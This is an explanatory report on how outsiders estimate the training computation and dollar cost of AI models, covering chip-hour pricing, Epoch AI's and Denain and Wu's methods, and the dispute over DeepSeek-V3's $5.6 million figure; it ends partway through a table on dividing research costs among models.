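Models trained with more computation tend to score higher on tests, and the method based on test scores relies on this. Epoch AI collects the results of models whose training computation is known and fits a curve for each test that relates score to computation. For a model whose training computation is undisclosed, it uses each curve to estimate the computation from the model's score, then combines the estimates from many tests. Anyone with API access to a model can run the tests, but there may be no scores for a model that the company never releases.

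Benchmark scores rise slowly with computation, so a small difference in score produces a large difference in estimated computation. Epoch AI found that accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, rises by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training computation above 10²⁴ FLOP. A model that scores 6 points higher because of better data or methods would therefore seem to have used about three times as much computation as it did.

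This kind of error is likely, because developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same computation. Llama 3 70B took about twice as much computation to train as DeepSeek-V3 but did much worse on tests. GPT-5 probably took less than OpenAI's earlier GPT-4.5 but did better on many tasks. Estimating computation from scores alone would put both pairs in the wrong order. Epoch AI reduces the problem by fitting its curves to models of similar efficiency, but that requires a judgement about how efficient the undisclosed model is.

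Evidence about a developer's computers can be more direct. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI had better information about the cluster than about the number of operations, so it worked out the cost from chip-hours, without a FLOP figure. It estimated that the cluster had 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, and that the run lasted 90 to 165 days. The two low figures give 86 million chip-hours, and the two high figures give 396 million. Epoch AI's range for the total would be narrower, because both quantities are unlikely to be at the same extreme.

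A developer's total computing capacity can also set an upper limit on the computation in its final training run. OpenAI has disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centres it uses, which grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Epoch AI converts OpenAI's capacity to the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips. But the same chips also serve customers and run experiments, so total capacity is a poor guide to the size of any one training run. Epoch AI knows a good deal about xAI's Colossus data centres and is less certain about Anthropic.

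### Working out Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 246 million H100-hours, about what 100,000 chips would provide in 100 days. The estimate starts from what is known about the training of the previous model, Grok 3, and adds an assumption about how much more xAI used for Grok 4. Epoch AI warns that xAI's public statements, on which this largely depends, are often vague.

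According to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, Grok 4 used ten times as much computation for reinforcement learning as Grok 3. That ratio is hard to use without knowing how much Grok 3 used. Suppose both models had the same amount of pre-training. If Grok 3's reinforcement learning took 2% as much computation as its pre-training, Grok 4's would take 20% as much. If Grok 3's took 10%, Grok 4's would take as much computation as pre-training, doubling the total relative to pre-training alone.

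At full 16-bit speed, 246 million H100-hours would produce 8.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Utilization of 30% to 50% would reduce that to between 2.6 and 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But much of the run was reinforcement learning. If that took half of the chip-hours, at 5% to 20% utilization, the total would fall to between 1.5 and 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Epoch AI's own figure for Grok 4 is higher, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which made it the largest known training run as of mid-2026. Combined with 246 million chip-hours, this would mean a utilization of 57%, which is above the range Epoch AI considers typical and surprising for a run with so much reinforcement learning. The two figures probably rest on different assumptions. A reader can be fairly confident that Grok 4 took a few times 10²⁶ operations, but can't tell whether it took 2 × 10²⁶ or 5 × 10²⁶. Either estimate depends mainly on what xAI said about Grok 3 and the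 step up from it, and little on Grok 4's price or test scores.

Epoch AI sorts the estimates in its database into three levels of confidence. The 90% range extends a factor of 3 either way for "confident" estimates, 10 for "likely" ones and 31 for "speculative" ones, so a speculative estimate of 10²⁶ FLOP has a range of about 3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁷. The estimate for GPT-4 is speculative because it depends on second-hand reports about the chips and the length of the run. The European Commission expects developers, who have their own records, to be accurate to within 30%.

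### Common errors

The most damaging mistake is to count all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model instead of only the active ones. For DeepSeek-V3, this gives 6 × 671 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 18 times too high. It would also put the model well above the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with "systemic risk", when the real figure is about a third of that threshold. We can detect the mistake here from the chip-hours, because the H800s would have had to run at more than six times their 16-bit peak. This check is often impossible for an API-based model.

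Mixing number formats causes smaller errors that are harder to notice. For example, an analyst who knows only DeepSeek-V3's chip-hours might multiply them by the H800's 8-bit speed and the 30% to 50% utilization typical of 16-bit training. The result would be 4.4 to 7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the whole range is too high. Chip makers also advertise even higher peak speeds for calculations in which many of the numbers are zero. Some papers count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation, while chip specifications count two, so the papers' totals need doubling before they are compared with others.

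Adding up the computation used for several models can count the same pre-training twice if one model is built on another. Epoch AI's database includes the base model's pre-training in the computation of any model made from it, and the European Commission takes the same approach. This makes sense for a single model, since R1 could not exist without DeepSeek-V3's pre-training. R1's total on this basis is about 2.93 million chip-hours. Adding DeepSeek-V3's 2.79 million would give 5.7 million for the pair, although DeepSeek used only about 2.9 million. To avoid this, Denain and Wu counted each base model once when they added up a company's training runs.

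The opposite mistake is to treat one stage as the whole. A Reuters story carried by CTV News reported that R1 was trained for a total of 80 hours on 512 chips. Those 80 hours cover only the last stage, which used 41,000 of the 147,000 chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for R1, and about 1.4% of the total including the base model.

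## Putting a price on the computation

Once an analyst knows how many chip-hours a training run took, they choose a price per chip-hour. This can be the rent a cloud company would charge for the chip or the hourly cost to a company that owns it. DeepSeek-V3's training run took 2.788 million chip-hours, and its estimated cost ranges from $2.9 million to $11.6 million depending on which published price is used.

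### Renting the chips

Renting gives the simpler formula:

Cost of the run = chip-hours × rental price per chip-hour

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* multiplies 2.788 million GPU hours by $2 an hour to get $5.576 million, the source of DeepSeek's well-known $5.6 million figure. At $1.50 an hour the same run would cost $4.2 million, and at $3 it would cost $8.4 million.

The $2 rental price was an assumption. DeepSeek did not report a bill and may never have received one, because it seems to have owned its chips. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) write in *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres. They put the cost of its servers, some of which it shares with the hedge fund High-Flyer, at about $1.6 billion. *DeepSeek*, an article on the German technology news site heise, calls the rental costs hypothetical.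 The $5.6 million is an estimate of what someone else would have paid to rent the chips for the final run, and it excludes the cost of earlier research.

Other developers of open-weight models have used almost the same price. The table in *Buy versus Build an LLM* gives $0.53 million for MiniMax-M1's 258,048 hours of reinforcement learning, or $2.05 an hour, and Ai2 used $2 for Olmo 3. The table lists 2.1 million H100-hours for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b but no dollar figure. At $2 an hour, they would cost $4.2 million. Because the hourly prices are nearly identical, comparing these dollar figures amounts to comparing chip-hours and can't show whether one developer got its chips more cheaply than another.

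Market rents suggest that $2 an hour per chip was a reasonable guess. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000*, from September 2026, lists a server with eight H800s at 69,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract. At that rate, about 12 yuan or $1.70 per chip-hour, DeepSeek-V3's run would cost $4.7 million. But the quote dates from almost two years after the run, and rents can change quickly. H100 rents rose 35% during 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

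Rents also depend on the contract and the seller. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* uses the price for a three-year commitment by default, even for short runs, because quotes from cloud companies showed that customers could negotiate prices well below the published ones. But long contracts do not always bring a large discount. In October 2026 a Chinese provider offered H100 servers for 84,000 yuan a month over five years, only 3% less than a one-year quote of 87,000 yuan, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates*.

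*AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) explains that the largest cloud companies can raise money most cheaply but charge much more than firms that specialize in renting out AI chips. Outsiders often cannot see what customers pay. An analyst quoted in Yicai Global's *Shanghai Metals Market Launches Computing Power Rental Price Index* (2026) describes actual transaction prices in China as opaque.

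An error in the chip-hours causes a proportional error in the estimated cost. *Puro-2B* (2026), a paper on training a small model cheaply, compares models by multiplying reported chip-hours by standard rental rates. Where a developer reported no hours, it estimates them from the model's size and training tokens. If the developer did not disclose its hardware and utilization either, the paper assumes H100s running at 70% of peak speed. The estimated cost would be twice as high at 35%, the utilization DeepSeek-V3 reached in pre-training.

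### Owning the chips

For a company that owns its chips, an analyst has to build up the cost of an hour from the price of the equipment:

Cost per chip-hour = (price of chip, server and network) ÷ (service life in hours × share of hours in use) + energy per hour

The price here is per chip. A server holds the chips, usually eight, along with ordinary processors and memory, and the network joins the servers into a cluster. The share of hours in use is different from utilization, since a chip can run around the clock and still reach only 35% of its peak speed.

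Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, put the price of an H100 server at about $190,000, or $250,000 with network, storage and other equipment, which is $31,250 for each of its eight chips. The H800 can do as many calculations a second as the H100, so the H100's price is a usable stand-in for the H800's. Spread over four years of constant use, $31,250 comes to 89 cents per chip-hour.

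Patel and Nishball's energy figures imply that each chip, with its share of the server, network and cooling, draws about 1.8 kilowatts. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity adds 14 cents an hour per chip, for a total of $1.04. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3's run would cost $2.9 million. With a service life of six years, it would cost $2.1 million.

This simple formula leaves out the costs of the building, maintenance, and interest on the money used to buy the chips. Patel and Nishball use $1.42 an hour for an owner's full cost, without any profit from renting the chips out. At that rate the run would cost $4.0 million.

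DeepSeek may have paid far more for its hardware, because US export controls made Nvidia's chips scarce in China. In 2023, TechPowerUp priced an H800 at about 250,000 yuan ($35,000), while Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's AI GPUs Are Selling for up to $70,000 in China* reported prices as high as 500,000 yuan. These prices cover only the chip. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* suggests multiplying a chip's price by 1.64 to cover the rest of the server and by another 1.23 to cover the network, which brings the two prices to about $71,000 and $141,000 per chip.

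| How the hour is priced | Price per chip-hour | Cost of DeepSeek-V3's final run |
|---|---|---|
| Rented, low price | $1.50 | $4.2 million |
| Rented, DeepSeek's assumption | $2.00 | $5.6 million |
| Rented, high price | $3.00 | $8.4 million |
| Owned for four years, US price of an H100 server | $1.04 | $2.9 million |
| Owned, Patel and Nishball's full cost | $1.42 | $4.0 million |
| Owned for four years, H800 bought for $35,000 | $2.16 | $6.0 million |
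| Owned for four years, H800 bought for $70,000 | $4.17 | $11.6 million |

The last row is probably much too high. The multipliers overstate costs when the chip is scarce but the rest of the server is not. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek's servers cost $1.6 billion. By heise's count, that covers about 60,000 chips, or an average of about $27,000 per chip with the server included. Half of those chips were cheaper H20s, but DeepSeek would still have had to pay several times the average for its H800s to reach the last row. Prices do differ between countries, though. In 2026, a server with eight newer B300 chips cost about $550,000 in the United States and about $1 million in China, according to The Standard's *Prices of Nvidias B300 server at US1 million in China*.

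*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) independently estimates from the size of the model that DeepSeek's training run took about 2.5 million chip-hours and cost $2.9 million, or $1.16 per chip-hour. The chip-hours are within about 10% of DeepSeek's figure, but the dollar cost is about half, so most of the difference comes from the price per chip-hour.

### Pricing 41 models both ways

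The 2024 study by Cottier, Rahman and their co-authors set the method for pricing frontier models. They began with 796 notable models in Epoch AI's database and kept the 276 that were released between October 2015 and December 2023 and had an estimate of training computation. They then selected every model that ranked among the ten largest by training computation at its release. The revised paper covers 41 models, while Epoch AI's web summary of June 2024 covers up to 45. To price the models, the researchers collected 52 purchase prices and 90 rental prices for 24 types of chip.

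Their ownership method does not spread the price evenly over a fixed service life. It estimates how much market value the chips lose during the run as newer chips offer more computing for the same money. The researchers put this loss at about 28% a year, so a chip that is a year old starts the run at 72% of its purchase price. Their formula is:

Hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

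In the formula, 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is the yearly rate at which chips lose value, in a form that suits short runs. A new chip that costs $31,250 with its server and network comes to $1.15 an hour, compared with 89 cents if its cost is spread evenly over four years. A year-old chip comes to 83 cents. When the researchers tried slower and faster rates of loss that were consistent with their data, average costs fell by 15% or rose by 10%.

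The researchers estimated energy costs separately, assuming that Nvidia servers draw 75% of their rated power on average, adding an allowance for cooling, and using the year's average industrial electricity price. In their ownership estimates, chips made up 44% of the cost of a final run on average, the rest of the servers 29%, the network 17% and energy 9%.

Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of a frontier training run had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 when based on owning the hardware, and 2.6 when based on renting it. Their revised paper puts the rental figure at 2.5, with a 90% range of 2.1 to 3.1. The two methods give similar growth rates, even though rental costs were about twice as high on average. An analyst can use either to estimate a trend, as long as every model is priced the same way.

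GPT-4 was the most expensive model in the study, at an estimated $40 million under the ownership approach. Buying the hardware that trained it would have cost about $800 million, 20 times as much. The researchers considered their ownership estimates accurate only to within a factor of three or four for models trained on Nvidia chips, so GPT-4's cost could plausibly have been between $12 million and $160 million.

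### Google's own chips

Google designs its own TPUs and does not sell them, so the researchers had no purchase price to use and made two estimates. From the cost of making an Nvidia H100, they estimated that a fourth-generation TPU cost Google about $2,200 to make. An Nvidia chip of similar performance would have sold for about $12,100. The manufacturing figure is too low because it excludes Google's design costs, and the Nvidia figure is too high because it includes Nvidia's profit. The researchers took the geometric mean, about $5,200, and the result for each earlier generation was also close to $5,000.

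This largely explains why Gemini Ultra looks so cheap. Epoch AI estimates that it used more than twice as much training computation as GPT-4, yet its ownership cost was only $30 million. The hardware would have cost more than twice as much at the price of equivalent Nvidia chips. The lower figure is closer to what Google spent, and the higher one is closer to what a company without its own chips would spend. The uncertainty about Google's costs also affects the trend, since leaving out all the models trained on TPUs raises the growth rate of costs from 2.4 to about 3 times a year.

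### Checking the estimates, and adding staff

The researchers could check their results against only two models whose developers had published both the computing used and the cost. Meta's training log for OPT-175B implies a cost of about $1.98 million, which is closer to the rental method's estimate of $1.5 million than to the ownership method's $0.7 million. For BLOOM-176B, a model from an international research project, the researchers worked out a cost of about $1.2 million from the project's grant and energy records. The ownership method's estimate of $0.8 million was closer to that figure than the rental method's $2.0 million. The researchers still recommend the ownership method for frontier models, but these two small checks do little to confirm that choice.

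For GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, the researchers also estimated the full cost of development, including staff. To allow for experiments, they multiplied the computation of the final run by a median factor of 2.2. To estimate staff costs, they counted the contributors named in each model's paper and guessed how much of their time each had given, typically 20%. They then multiplied this by the length of the project and by annual pay, which had a median of $330,000 including taxes, benefits and shares. Without the shares, staff costs fall from 29–49% of the total to 19–33%.

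The number of contributors listed rose from 25 in GPT-3's paper to 284 in GPT-4's, while the hardware cost of development rose from $4 million to $90 million, so staff's share of the cost barely changed. Gemini Ultra had the highest staff share, 49%, because its paper listed 941 people and Google's chips were cheap. The researchers warn against projecting these shares onto later models. Their method also needs a list of contributors, which outsiders have only if the developer publishes one.

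### What the data show now

The study's data stop at the end of 2023, so its dollar figures are out of date. Epoch AI has since extended the ownership estimates. Its table lists Meta's Llama 3 405B at $50 million and xAI's Grok 4 at $500 million, in 2023 dollars, and still shows growth of 2.4 times a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard last updated in November, shows 3.5 times instead. The rates differ because the lower one is measured from 2016 and the higher one from 2020 (*Sovereign by necessity*, 2026).

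Llama 3 405B is a good test of cost estimates because Meta published the chip-hours. Its 30.8 million hours would cost $44 million at $1.42 an hour and $62 million at $2, so Epoch AI's estimate of $50 million falls within that range. Patel and Nishball put the same model's pre-training at only $29 million. They timed a benchmark in which the chips reached 54% utilization, while Meta's own run reached 41%.

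If Epoch AI's $500 million estimate for Grok 4 is based on its estimate of 246 million H100-hours, the cost is just over $2 an hour. This is an ownership estimate, but it matches the rental price that DeepSeek assumed and is well above Patel and Nishball's $1.42. The rule that renting costs twice as much as owning describes the average for one set of models up to 2023, and using it to convert between ownership and rental estimates today would be a mistake.

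The most expensive run with a published estimate cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which tracks Epoch AI's data up to July 2026. But Epoch AI's table has no Anthropic models and nothing from OpenAI after GPT-4, so it may well be missing more expensive runs. For these models, the number of chip-hours is more uncertain than the price per hour. At $2 an hour, Epoch AI's low and high estimates for GPT-4.5, 86 million and 396 million chip-hours, would cost $172 million and $792 million. For an open-weight model whose developer has published the hours, most of the uncertainty is in the price.

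### Choosing the right price

For a newcomer with no chips, the rental price is the relevant one, because buying makes sense only for a company that can keep the chips busy for years. In September 2026 an H100 server in China cost about 3.4 million yuan to buy and up to 85,000 yuan a month to rent, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*. At the highest rent, 40 months of payments would equal the purchase price, excluding electricity, and a two-month training run on the server would cost 170,000 yuan.

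An established developer already has its chips, and the ownership method measures how much of their value a training run used up. But using the chips for training may also mean giving up rent. SpaceX rents computing capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, and says in its stock-market filing that such deals let it "monetize unused compute capacity", according to *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026). If SpaceX took chips back from a customer to train a model, the run would cost it the lost rent, which could be much more than the wear on the chips.

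Idle time makes both methods harder to apply. Suppose a developer rented 2,048 chips for a year at $2 an hour each, for a total of $35.9 million, and used 16% of the hours to train a model like DeepSeek-V3. If experiments and other models filled the remaining hours, charging the run $5.6 million would be fair. If the chips sat idle for the rest of the year, the developer would have spent $35.9 million on one model. Setup can also leave chips idle. Patel and Nishball's 2024 article mentions customers who spend a day or two installing software on a rented cluster before they can use it, and each day would cost this developer about $98,000.

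Owners have the same problem, which is why the formula includes the share of hours in use. *The Price of Reasoning* (2026), a paper on machine translation, describes a similar calculation of hourly cost that includes depreciation, power, maintenance and idle time. If the owner in the $1.04 example used its chips only half the time, the hardware cost of each working hour would double to $1.78, and DeepSeek-V3's run would cost $5.4 million, almost as much as renting at $2. Part of the rent a customer pays covers the hours when nobody rents the chips.

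## Adding the research behind the final run

The prices in the previous section apply to chip-hours that went into the released model. Development cost also includes the research that led to that model, and outsiders can estimate the cost of that research in two ways. They can multiply the cost of the final run by a factor that allows for experiments, or they can start from the company's total research spending and work out what share went to final runs. Either way, they have to decide how to divide the cost of research that contributed to several models.

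### What the final run leaves out

Each small experiment uses little computation, but developers run many of them. According to Interconnects, laboratories usually test ideas for pre-training in thousands of runs on models with about 1 billion to 7 billion parameters, so that they rarely waste a full-size run. Training a 3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP. A thousand such runs would take 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than half the computation of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training. Interconnects guesses that DeepSeek's pre-training experiments used two to four times as much computation as the company reported for the model itself.

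Post-training requires its own experiments. Ai2 researchers fine-tuned about 1,000 models before they settled on the recipe for Tülu 3, an earlier Ai2 project. An estimate that covered only the final run would include just one of those models.

Some of this work is publicly documented. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) lists the technical innovations in five leading open models and, for each one, adds up the computation of every model trained for the paper that introduced it. The method works only where developers have described their techniques, so it suits open models better than API-based ones. It also misses unpublished failures, and some papers give too little detail to count. The total may include research that other organizations paid for, so it measures the field's spending on the ideas rather than one developer's.

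Developers often reuse a technique in later models. Multi-head latent attention, which greatly reduces the memory DeepSeek's models need when they answer requests, took a team several months to develop, according to Patel and colleagues. DeepSeek released it with DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024 and used it again in V3. The final-run figure for V3 excludes the cost of that work, and an analyst who wanted to include it would have to decide how much to assign to V2.

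According to Interconnects, DeepSeek also used an early reasoning model, R1 Lite, to generate synthetic data for V3. V3's 2.788 million chip-hours do not include the time chips spent running R1 Lite to produce this training data. They also exclude failed runs and models that a company decides not to release, whose costs cannot be assigned to any published model.

Salaries add to the cost of computing. Epoch AI calculated both costs for MiniMax and Z.ai from the accounts the companies published to sell shares in January 2026. MiniMax spent $48 million on staff and $142 million on R&D compute (computing for research and training) in the first nine months of 2025. Z.ai spent $72 million on staff and $183 million on R&D compute in the first half of the year. Staff made up 25% of the combined total at MiniMax and 28% at Z.ai. The staff figures cover all employees, including those not involved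 in research.

The newest cost to add is the AI that researchers use at work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the median researcher's use in October at $2,400 a day, valued at the list prices outside customers pay. OpenAI reports that in mid-August the median was a little above $600 a day, and the heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000 a day. Emberson found the same pace of growth in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

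Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000 a year, nearly twice the $330,000 median pay that Cottier and colleagues used for AI researchers. But OpenAI does not pay its own list prices. If half of the list price were profit, about the share Epoch AI inferred for OpenAI's sales in 2024, the computing would cost $300,000 a year per researcher. Adding this to a company's R&D compute could count it twice, because that total may already include the chips that run the researchers' AI.

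### Working down from total spending

For companies that disclose their research spending, Denain and Wu estimated the share that went to final training runs. Their March 2026 article compares MiniMax and Z.ai with OpenAI, and its method has four steps.

First, they found each company's R&D compute for a year. For MiniMax and Z.ai, they used the stock-market documents. OpenAI had published no accounts, so they relied on an earlier Epoch AI estimate, which drew on press reports about documents the company had shown to investors.

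Second, they matched the spending to models released one quarter later. For example, they matched MiniMax's spending from October 2024 through September 2025 with the models it released in 2025.

Third, they took the computation used in each final run from Epoch AI's database, or estimated a range if the developer had disclosed too little. They then converted the computation to dollars using assumed ranges for utilization and the rental price of a chip.

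The last step was a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with different plausible inputs to see how much the answer varies. Denain and Wu made 50,000 random draws. Each draw picked one price per chip-hour, mostly between $1.50 and $3, and one level of utilization, and applied both to all the models. If the assumed price is too low for one model, it is probably too low for all of them, so separate draws for each model would have wrongly let a high estimate for one cancel a low estimate for another.

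| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of spending | 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| R and D compute | About $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Share spent on final runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Final runs in dollars, from that share | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |

All three companies used most of their research computing for something other than the released models. Denain and Wu give a 90% range for only one version of these ratios, MiniMax without its video models, which has a median of 12.2% and a range of 6.4% to 23.5%. Each end of the range is a factor of 1.9 from the median, and uncertainty about price and utilization could account for nearly all of that spread. The same spread would put Z.ai's 12.3% between about 6% and 24%, and MiniMax's 22.6% between about 12% and 43%.

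The ratios compare dollars, not operations. Chips tend to be less busy during experiments than during a final run, because jobs fail and researchers stop to look for bugs. If the chips in final runs achieved twice the utilization of the rest, final runs that took 12% of the money would have performed 21% of the operations. A regulator estimating a company's total research computation from its largest run would need the share of operations, which nobody outside the company can measure.

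### What could change the three ratios

The OpenAI figure depends on an assumption about how many years the company spread its research costs over. Journalists reported that in 2024 OpenAI spent $3 billion on computing to train models and $1 billion on "research compute" that it was spreading over multiple years. Epoch AI assumed that this meant two years, so it estimated that OpenAI spent $2 billion on research computing that year, for a total of $5 billion. If the period were three years, the total would be $6 billion and the final runs' share would fall to 8%. If the $1 billion were the full research cost, the share would rise to 12%. Epoch AI added the two categories together because outsiders do not know how OpenAI separates "training" from "research". The investor documents dated from September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter of the year were projections.

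The other side of the ratio, the cost of final runs, depends mostly on GPT-4.5. The middle of Epoch AI's ranges for the number of chips, the length of the run and the price per chip-hour ($1.50 to $3) gives a cost of about $390 million, or four-fifths of the $480 million for all of OpenAI's final runs. GPT-4o, which far more people used, comes to only about $33 million on similar assumptions. If the estimates of chips, days and price are independent, GPT-4.5's final run could plausibly have cost between $200 million and $750 million, or 4% to 15% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending.

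MiniMax has a similar problem with Hailuo 02, a video generation model. MiniMax disclosed too little about its training for a precise estimate, so Denain and Wu put its cost between $5 million and $51 million, with a median of $18 million. They considered this reasonable because Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue in 2025. MiniMax's other final runs cost about $17 million in total, so final runs take about 16% of its research computing if Hailuo 02 is at the bottom of its range and 48%, barely a minority, if it is at the top.

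Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers the ratio to 12.2%, close to the other two companies' ratios. Denain and Wu point out that this figure is too low because it removes Hailuo's final runs but keeps the experiments behind them in the total. If those experiments' share of research computing matched Hailuo's share of revenue, the ratio for the remaining models would be about 18%.

The MiniMax total is also somewhat uncertain. Denain and Wu give $141 million for the twelve months to September 2025, while Epoch AI gives $142 million for the last nine of those months. The figures conflict if they measure the same thing. If the nine-month figure is correct and MiniMax spent at a similar rate in the previous quarter, the yearly total would be about $189 million and the ratio would be 17%.

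For Z.ai, the $216 million covers only fees to outside computing companies. Z.ai also owns and leases some equipment, and its documents do not show how much of that it used for research. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from the computation they used, regardless of where they took place, so leaving out research on equipment Z.ai owns or leases makes the ratio too high. Another $50 million of such research would reduce it from 12.3% to 10%. If Epoch AI's figure of $183 million for the first half of 2025 uses the same definition, Z.ai spent only $33 million in the previous six months, and its spending on research computing grew more than fivefold from one half-year to the next. It seems at least as likely that the definitions differ.

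Denain and Wu give two conflicting utilization ranges for reinforcement learning, 5% to 20% and 1% to 10%, and the discrepancy affects the cost estimate for every model that went through it. The lower range appears in the appendix that describes the simulation, so it may be the one used for the results, but Denain and Wu's newsletter version has the same discrepancy. If a model's reinforcement learning took a tenth as many operations as its pre-training, it would add 23% to the cost of pre-training at the middle of the higher range and 72% at the middle of the lower one. Using the lower range instead of the higher would therefore raise the cost of the whole run by about 40%, and a ratio like Z.ai's would rise from 12% to 17%.

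These problems make the differences between the companies unreliable. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a higher share on final runs, because they can learn from the leaders which ideas work. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai does not. The broader finding is more reliable, because it would take several errors in the same direction to push the share of final runs above half at OpenAI or Z.ai.

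### The dispute over DeepSeek's cost

In January 2025, people argued about whether DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure reflected what the company had really spent. Patel and colleagues, writing for SemiAnalysis, said the figure was wrong as a total and compared it to treating one item on a product's parts list as the cost of the whole product. They estimated that DeepSeek's servers cost $1.6 billion and that operating them cost $944 million.

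DeepSeek stated in its technical report that the $5.6 million excluded earlier research and ablation experiments, in which researchers remove or change one part of a design to see the effect. Interconnects, which had published a similar criticism, added DeepSeek's statement to its article after a reader pointed it out, and explained that its complaint was mainly about how the public had understood the number.

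The best argument for calling $5.6 million "the cost" is that anyone can check the chip-hours behind it against the model's size and training tokens. Other developers' final runs can be priced the same way, so the figure is good for comparisons. It is also roughly what the computing would cost a company that already knew exactly what to do, which is hard to learn from an open-weight release. Interconnects argues that the number would be true at face value if DeepSeek had also released its training data and code, but that without them a competitor has to hire expensive specialists and rediscover the missing steps.

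The best argument for the $1.6 billion figure is that DeepSeek could not have found its training method without a large stock of chips. A government or company that wanted to build a similar laboratory would have to pay for the capacity to run experiments and raise most of the money before it had a model. The price of the final run is therefore of little use to anyone deciding whether to enter the market, or whether export controls can keep others out.

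However, $1.6 billion is far too high a figure for the cost of DeepSeek-V3. High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded DeepSeek, uses the same servers for trading, and DeepSeek uses them to answer customers' requests and train other models. Patel and colleagues believed that the two companies had access to around 50,000 chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. V3's final run used 1.6% of the hours that those 20,000 H800s and H100s could supply in a year, and most of the chips still had years of use left.

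An estimate of V3's development cost would fall somewhere between the two, and depends on the allowance for experiments.

| What the figure includes | Estimate | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Final run only | $5.6 million | DeepSeek's chip-hours at $2 |
| Final run and pre-training experiments | $17 million to $28 million | Interconnects' guess that experiments took two to four times as much |
| Final run and a typical share of all research computing | $25 million to $58 million | Denain and Wu's highest and lowest ratios |
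| Running the whole company for a year | About $500 million | Interconnects' estimate |
| Buying all the servers | About $1.6 billion | Patel and colleagues' estimate |

The middle rows are the closest to V3's development cost, but they are also the weakest estimates, because no one outside DeepSeek knows how many experiments it ran. The third row applies ratios from whole companies to a single model, and it would be too low if DeepSeek spent unusually heavily on research that year. The first three rows exclude staff costs. The V3 report lists 139 technical authors, whose pay could easily exceed $10 million a year, according to Interconnects.

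The last two rows are closer than they look when both are expressed as annual costs. The $1.6 billion of servers costs $400 million a year when spread over four years. If the $944 million in operating costs covers the same four years, the total is about $640 million a year, not far from Interconnects' $500 million.

### Arcee's whole bill

Arcee, the start-up behind Trinity Large, is one of the few developers to have given a single figure for a whole project. In an account that Interconnects published with an interview, the company says it spent $20 million on computing, salaries, data, storage and operations to produce four models in six months, the biggest of which was Trinity Large.

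VentureBeat wrote that Arcee had committed the same $20 million to a single training run, which would imply an implausible price of more than $12 per chip-hour. By Arcee's own description, the money covered more than that run. If its Nvidia B300 chips rented for $3 to $5 an hour, the run's 1.6 million chip-hours would have cost $4.9 million to $8.1 million, or 24% to 41% of the budget. Six months' pay for 30 people would take up to $5 million at the rates Cottier and colleagues used for large laboratories, and the rest would have to cover data, experiments and the three smaller models.

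The final run must have taken a larger share of Arcee's computing costs than of its whole budget, so that share was probably larger than at OpenAI, MiniMax or Z.ai. Arcee said it could not afford unlimited retries. According to Mint, it had raised only $50 million in total, and built a 4.5-billion-parameter model before attempting the large one. A company in that position has to run fewer experiments and accept a greater chance that the big run will fail.

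Arcee's figure also depends on the terms it got from its partners. It names Datology as its partner for training data and Prime Intellect as its partner for computing, and another developer might not get the same terms. Even with a figure for the whole effort, the cost of Trinity Large alone remains unclear, because the large model shared staff and much of its research with the smaller ones. Dividing the $20 million equally among the four models gives $5 million each, which is obviously wrong for models of such different sizes.

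### Dividing research among several models

Suppose Heron's developer spends $200 million on research in a year and releases three models. Wren, which is small and cheap to use, comes out in the spring, Heron in the summer, and Kestrel, which makes videos, in the autumn. Their final runs cost $4 million, $24 million and $12 million. Research and final runs together cost $240 million, and the final runs are 17% of that, within the range that Denain and Wu found.

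All three models use the $200 million of research, and no record shows which model needed which experiment. The developer could split the cost in proportion to the computation in each final run, so that Heron takes 60%, Kestrel 30% and Wren 10%. It could split the cost by revenue instead, and if customers prefer the cheap model, Wren might take 50%, Heron 30% and Kestrel 20%. Or it could charge everything to Wren, the first model, on the grounds that Wren could not have existed without the research and the later models reused it for free.

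| Model | Final run | Research divided by computation | Research divided by revenue | All research charged to the first model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wren | $4 million | $24 million | $104 million | $204 million |
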